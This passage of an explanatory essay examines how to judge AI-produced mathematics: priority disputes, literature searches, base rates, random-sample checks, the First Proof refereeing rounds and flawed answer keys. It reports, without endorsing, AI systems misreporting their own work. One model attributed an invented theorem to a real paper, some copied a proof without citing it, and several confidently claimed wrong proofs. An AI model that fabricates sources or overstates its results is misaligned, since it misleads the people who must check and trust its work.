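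The two sides also disagree about authorship. NPR reports that Buckmaster says OpenAI would have listed him as an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival. Washenko (2026) reports in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* that Bubeck denies asking for Alpöge's name to be removed. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would have recognised the pair's priority.

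On the public evidence, OpenAI's proof draws heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge was part of the reason OpenAI looked for it. Nobody has shown that the proof also drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's denial because the company holds the training records.

### An enzyme system studied in Copenhagen

A similar disagreement followed in biology, where Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

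These accounts can both be partly right. If the group hadn't published, a literature search could have found nothing, and Anthropic could have called the system novel in good faith, even though it wasn't new to the people who had been studying it. Whether Claude's work depended on theirs is a separate question. Findings shared with Claude in one conversation don't automatically become available in another, so it matters whether the group's material was in the conversation that led to the discovery or in the data used to train that version of Claude.

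Dated laboratory notebooks could establish what the group knew and when. Its conversations with Claude would show what the group shared, and Anthropic's records would show whether that material was used in training and what Claude was given during the discovery. If the material never reached Claude, then Claude would have independently rediscovered what the group already knew. If it did, Claude might still have added a step of its own, which the records could help to identify.

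### Which records outsiders have

Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October manuscripts, only ten came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts, and the other 362 had neither, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing all the prompts and reasoning, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

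The prompt can show whether the user supplied the main idea. "Try combining infinitely many layers" may contain it, whereas "Prove or disprove this statement" contains no method. Failed attempts and search logs are also useful evidence. Rethlas, the proof-writing agent from Liu's group, blocks literature searches in every other round of work. If it finds the main idea in a blocked round, the idea didn't come from a search in that round, but it could have come from an earlier search or from training.

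### How to search for an earlier result

The search should start with a precise statement of the theorem, because an earlier author may have proved a more general one under a different name. It should also cover the method if the method was announced as new.

1. Restate the result in the vocabularies of several fields. A number theorist would call 6, 10 and 15 a primitive set, while someone who studies ordered sets would call it an *antichain* under divisibility. A paper that uses one term may never mention the other. Models are useful for suggesting alternatives.

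2. Search for each version separately. Ordinary search engines match words, but some newer tools look for statements with similar meanings. Liu describes one called Matlas, built from 8.51 million mathematical statements in 435,000 papers and more than 1,900 textbooks. Competition problems, theses and papers in other languages may need separate searches, as problem 397 shows.

3. Follow citations forward from the nearest known theorem. Find the strongest published result that falls short of the new one, then look through the papers that cite it. Someone who improved on that result would normally have mentioned it. This fails if the earlier solver didn't know about the theorem, so it doesn't replace the first two steps.

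4. Ask the people who maintain the problem list what "open" means there, when they last checked the entry, and whether anyone has sent them a solution. Then ask a few specialists about unpublished drafts and talks, which no database will contain.

5. Ask the model for earlier solutions, and open every work it names. Gusev and Bernal Neira count a search only if someone, or an agent, has retrieved and read the source. They cite an audit of 49 papers by an AI system that checks its references, which found no invented ones among 1,814.

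6. Ask the developer what the system was shown. This includes the prompts, uploaded files, web pages it opened, and any hints from people who knew of related work. Ask also when its training data ends and whether that data included user conversations. If the developer declines to answer, the source of the idea remains unknown, even if the search finds no earlier solution.

Whoever does the search should write down the terms, databases and dates, so that the next person can look elsewhere instead of repeating it.

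### What an empty search proves

A result is more likely to be new if a search finds no earlier solution. How much more likely depends on how good the search is and how often such results turn out to be old. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 correct results are old, meaning that a solution already exists somewhere, and that a search finds 80 per cent of those. It identifies 32 old results and misses eight. The other 60 results are new, so 60 of the 68 results with empty searches, or 88 per cent, are new. If 80 of the 100 were old, the same search would miss 16, and only 20 of the 36 results with empty searches, or 56 per cent, would be new.

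Searching the same databases again adds little, because any papers they lacked the first time are still missing. A different kind of search, such as asking a specialist who has followed the problem for thirty years, is likely to add more. Many agents also can't open papers behind a paywall, so an agent's empty search may only mean that it couldn't read the right paper.

If the search finds a related theorem, someone has to compare it with the new one. The earlier paper may prove only a special case or need an extra condition. If it proves the whole result, the claim to be first is wrong, but the system didn't necessarily copy the proof. If the search finds nothing, an accurate announcement could read, "We found no earlier proof in these databases as of 1 October, and two specialists we asked knew of none."

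## Working out how often the system is right

To decide how far to trust a system's next result, a reader needs the base rate, which is the share of the system's results that are correct before anyone screens out the errors. Showing that one earlier result is valid and probably new doesn't help much. A list of successes can't supply the base rate either, because it leaves out the failed attempts.

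### Why 4,000 and 372 don't give a rate

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, then published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Dividing by 4,000 gives 18 per cent for the manuscripts and 9 per cent for the groups, but neither figure is a reliable success rate. Several manuscripts may deal with the same problem. According to International Business Times, the company published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out correct proofs of minor theorems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released no data on the problems the model failed to solve.

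Even an exact count of solved problems would give only the *success rate*, the share of problems that the system solves. Someone with an unchecked proof needs to know instead what share of the system's claimed proofs are correct. Two invented systems each solve 450 of 4,000 problems. In both cases, the developer removes most of the wrong answers and publishes 372 groups of results.

| | System that often gives up | System that always answers |
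|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Claimed proofs | 500 | 4,000 |
| Correct proofs | 450 | 450 |
| Success rate | 11% | 11% |
| Base rate | 90% | 11% |

An unchecked proof is probably right if it comes from the first system and probably wrong if it comes from the second, even though the two releases could look identical. OpenAI's model may be closer to the second, because its prompt discouraged it from giving up. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from the prompt that told the model to settle each problem and write out a complete proof, whether or not anyone had solved the problem before.

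The success rate behind the ten results that OpenAI released in August is also unknown. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be a very different record from ten in a thousand.

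The three withdrawals on the day after the October release don't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many of the 722 manuscripts somebody had read closely by then. Three in 722 is 0.4 per cent, but if only 60 had been read closely, the rate among those was 5 per cent. Three is a lower bound on the number of flawed manuscripts, since the others may also have flaws.

### What thirty random checks would show

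Experts could put an upper limit on the error rate without reading the whole release. Suppose they drew 30 of the 372 groups at random, checked every manuscript in them fully, and found them all sound. If 10 per cent of the groups were flawed, the chance of drawing 30 sound ones would be about 0.9^30, or 4 per cent. Because that is just below the usual 5 per cent threshold, the experts could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 10 per cent of the groups, or some 37, are flawed.

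Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. An exact calculation gives a slightly lower figure, about 34 groups, because the sample is a sizeable part of the collection.

At the 40 hours per manuscript assumed earlier, checking 30 groups would take about 2,300 hours, and dozens of false claims could still remain. If the experts found one of the 30 flawed, the limit would rise to about 15 per cent. To rule out even four flawed groups in the whole release, they would have to check about 196 groups and find them all sound.

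The calculation also assumes that the experts miss nothing. If they notice only 60 per cent of flawed groups, the limit rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Concentrating on the groups most likely to contain errors would be more efficient. Hindustan Times counts 127 solved problems with formal code, which leaves about 245 without. If all 30 groups came from those 245 and turned out to be sound, at most about 25 of the 245 would be flawed. Someone would still need to compare the formal statements of the other 127 with the announced claims, but that is usually quicker than refereeing a proof.

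The sample has to be random. Kevin Buzzard also looked at thirty manuscripts, but they were the ones connected with his own specialty (Infobae, 2026). Even if he had checked all thirty and found no errors, the 10 per cent limit would not apply to the whole release, because the model may be better or worse at number theory than at other subjects.

Famous problems are not a random sample either. By Xie's count, half of the 38 groups that Xie chose for their prominence had a formalised main result, compared with about a third of the whole release by Hindustan Times' count. If OpenAI checked its most prominent results more thoroughly, the error rate among them would underestimate the rate among the rest. Experts may also start with the papers that look most suspicious, which would make the estimate too high.

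Another remedy is to choose the problems at random before the system tries them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does this with OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures made by human mathematicians. The developer then can't choose which attempts to count after seeing the results.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures in early 2026 fixed its list in advance. It used Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose, to go through every conjecture labelled "open" in Thomas Bloom's database. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this job time-consuming and tedious for people.

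An answer could be wrong, or it could correctly answer a question that Erdős didn't mean to ask, which is easy to do when the wording in the database is loose. Even a correct answer to the intended question could be an old solution.

After expert evaluation, 13 problems counted as addressed, eight with old solutions and five with apparently new ones. Thirteen in 700 is about 2 per cent, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against calling this a success rate. The 13 include old solutions, and the 700 include problems that weren't really open. A base rate depends on how many of Aletheia's answers were wrong, not on how many problems it tried, so the 2 per cent isn't a base rate either. Liu credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions instead of five.

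Eight of the 13 results, or 62 per cent, were old. A literature search that finds 80 per cent of earlier solutions, as in the previous section's example, would miss an average of 1.6 of these eight. Only about 76 per cent of the results for which it found no earlier solution would then be new. This estimate applies to obscure problems like those on Bloom's list, since a solution to a famous problem would rarely go unnoticed.

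### Ten unpublished lemmas

The ten lemmas in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) avoided the problem of old solutions because the group had not published the proofs, each of which was roughly five pages or less. The group posted the proofs in encrypted form and released the key on 13 February, so participants couldn't read them during the test but everyone could compare solutions afterwards.

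In the group's own trials, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten lemmas, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Because the models always answered, their success rate and base rate were both 20 per cent.

The companies' internal systems did better. Howlett reports that five of the OpenAI model's ten proofs appeared to be correct. Aletheia seemed to have solved six lemmas, though experts disagreed about one of them. Each system solved several that the other didn't, and together they at least partially solved as many as eight.

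These figures are uncertain because the first round had no formal grading. Mathematicians discussed the answers on an online message board, and OpenAI's own count varied between five and six. According to an account from the Harvard Mathematics Department, some answers were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had guided the AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called his company's attempt a "side-sprint" and admitted its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

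*RMA* (2026) describes a stricter way to grade the same lemmas. At least three experts independently judged the answers to each lemma. An answer counted as correct if all of them accepted it, incorrect if all of them rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. This prevents a disputed proof from counting as correct because two of three experts accepted it.

According to *RMA*, Aletheia had no released solution for four of the lemmas. A majority of assessors therefore accepted its answer for every lemma it claimed to solve, whereas about half of OpenAI's ten answers were wrong. The two systems solved a similar share of the lemmas, but someone given a single proof would have had much better reason to trust it if it came from Aletheia.

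Even so, at least one of Aletheia's proofs was wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's proofs for problem 7. One is valid, but the other contains a well-hidden fatal error. The number of solved problems doesn't reflect this error, because a problem counts as solved if either proof works.

### The second round

For the second round the organisers ran every test themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe:

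1. Mathematicians supplied ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. An expert refereed each human proof.
2. The organisers ran four AI systems, all using models available to the public. Each system had 24 hours and received no human help.
3. They replaced the systems' names with those of animals, so that referees wouldn't know which system had written an answer.
4. Two or three experts refereed each answer, from a pool of 30. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict.

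An answer passed if it received one of the first two verdicts. Referees separated minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the correction.

| System | Answers | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
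| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

In all, 17 of the 39 answers (44 per cent) passed. Momus's score may be unfairly low, because its developers found signs of technical faults during the run. ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best system "six or seven" right. The organisers think it would plausibly have solved problem 6, but a guess about a missing answer shouldn't count towards a base rate.

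ProofCouncil mainly uses GPT-5.5 Pro, the model behind OpenAI's entry, and adds steps around it. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the cost at about $350 per problem for the full system and $12 for the plain model. On the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil solved six and the plain model four. Their results differed on only two problems, both in ProofCouncil's favour. If the systems were equally good, both differences would favour ProofCouncil a quarter of the time, so its advantage could be luck.

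Rejected answers also varied in how misleading they were. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced its answer in a few lines from a theorem almost identical to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem. A reader spends very little time on an admitted failure, so a useful record would count these separately from false claims.

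A pass meant that the mathematics was correct or nearly so, not that the answer was fit to publish. Three systems passed on problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two never cited it, and one copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels. Under the rules, referees were not to rate a correct, comprehensible answer below minor revisions for bad citations.

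Some of the referees' decisions were also close. They debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, because its main unproved claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports to test AI checkers. It drops one error-prone system and keeps only the answers on which the referees agreed, which leaves 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. Three correct proofs are too few to measure how often a checker wrongly rejects correct work, because a checker that does so 30 per cent of the time would still accept all three about a third of the time.

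The 44 per cent is not a rate for research mathematics in general, because the ten problems did not include easier ones. Several public models had failed to solve any of the ten in preliminary tests. A user could expect a better result on an easier lemma.

A sample of ten is also small. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five of ten problems, but its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. In the earlier table, a base rate of 50 per cent meant that 69 per cent of the proofs that passed a checker with a 58 per cent catch rate were sound. If the base rate can be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent, that share could be anywhere from 35 to 91 per cent.

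Developers have since run their own systems on the same problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten. AI models judged nine answers complete, and the tenth was a partial solution. Their verdicts aren't comparable with those of human referees who don't know which system they are grading. The human solutions have been online since 10 June, so anyone who reuses the problems has to stop the system from looking up the answers.

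### When the answer key is wrong

Human refereeing is slow, so most tests use a program that compares answers with an answer key. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of several hundred difficult problems whose answers are whole numbers or formulas. According to Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version of it in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. Not every error in a problem makes its answer wrong, but older scores are less reliable than they looked.

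If ten of the 100 answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a system that is always right will score only 90. A system that scores 95 must have matched at least five of the wrong answers. The key may have leaked into its training data, or the system may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

A programming test can have the same fault. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and automated tests check their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, picking ones that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so roughly 16 per cent of the benchmark is faulty even if the other 362 problems are sound. The 59.4 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems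 most likely to have faulty tests.

Referees can judge answers that an answer key doesn't cover. Problem 3 in First Proof's second round asked for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds. The contributors' solution relied on proving it for every probability up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions that seems to be new. It also found counterexamples for most larger probabilities, but it didn't find the contributors' argument. The referees passed this answer, but a program comparing it with the contributors' solution would probably have marked it wrong.

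### What a laboratory should disclose

Outsiders could judge a system's reliability much better if its developer published a few basic facts. In September 2026, after the dispute over Navier–Stokes, mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, and its members reportedly include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. On 29 September, the group recommended that companies release results promptly, through established academic channels where possible, and not use them as marketing.

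The group also asked companies to disclose the first four items in this table. The last two matter because the first round of First Proof left people unsure how much humans had helped and which answers were correct.

| What to disclose | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Withheld it |
| The prompts | Reportedly withheld them, but summarised the model's reasoning for ten results |
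| The problems attempted | Gave a total of about 4,000, without a list of failures |
| The computing cost | Gave estimates and an average |
| Human help | Named no human authors |
| The level of verification | Supplied Lean proofs for some results and warned that others might contain errors |

International Business Times reports that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer say that ten results came with their prompts.

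The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. thezvi names the result about zeros of the Riemann zeta function as one of the few exceptions. Readers would need to know which results were exceptions and what people contributed to each.

OpenAI says it consulted the advisory group when developing its release process. It published rules for revising and citing the manuscripts, and is considering having an outside community host them in a way that would meet the recommendations. It disclosed less in September, when it announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them or give a release date. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks that in October OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

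Companies have understandable reasons to hold some of this back. Details of an unreleased model could help competitors, and a list of failures could embarrass the company. Classifying every failure would also take a lot of work, because somebody has to read a confidently written proof to find out it is wrong. But a company can list the problems it posed, and mark the ones for which its model produced a supposed solution, without checking any proofs. Outsiders could then draw and check their own random sample, if the company also let them see the unpublished answers.

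The second round of First Proof shows that much fuller disclosure is possible. The organisers published every prompt, answer, log, cost and referee report, including those for failed answers. OpenAI accepted these terms for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and was the only AI company with its own entry. The rules allowed only publicly available models, so the round gives no base rate for the stronger internal models behind the most famous results.
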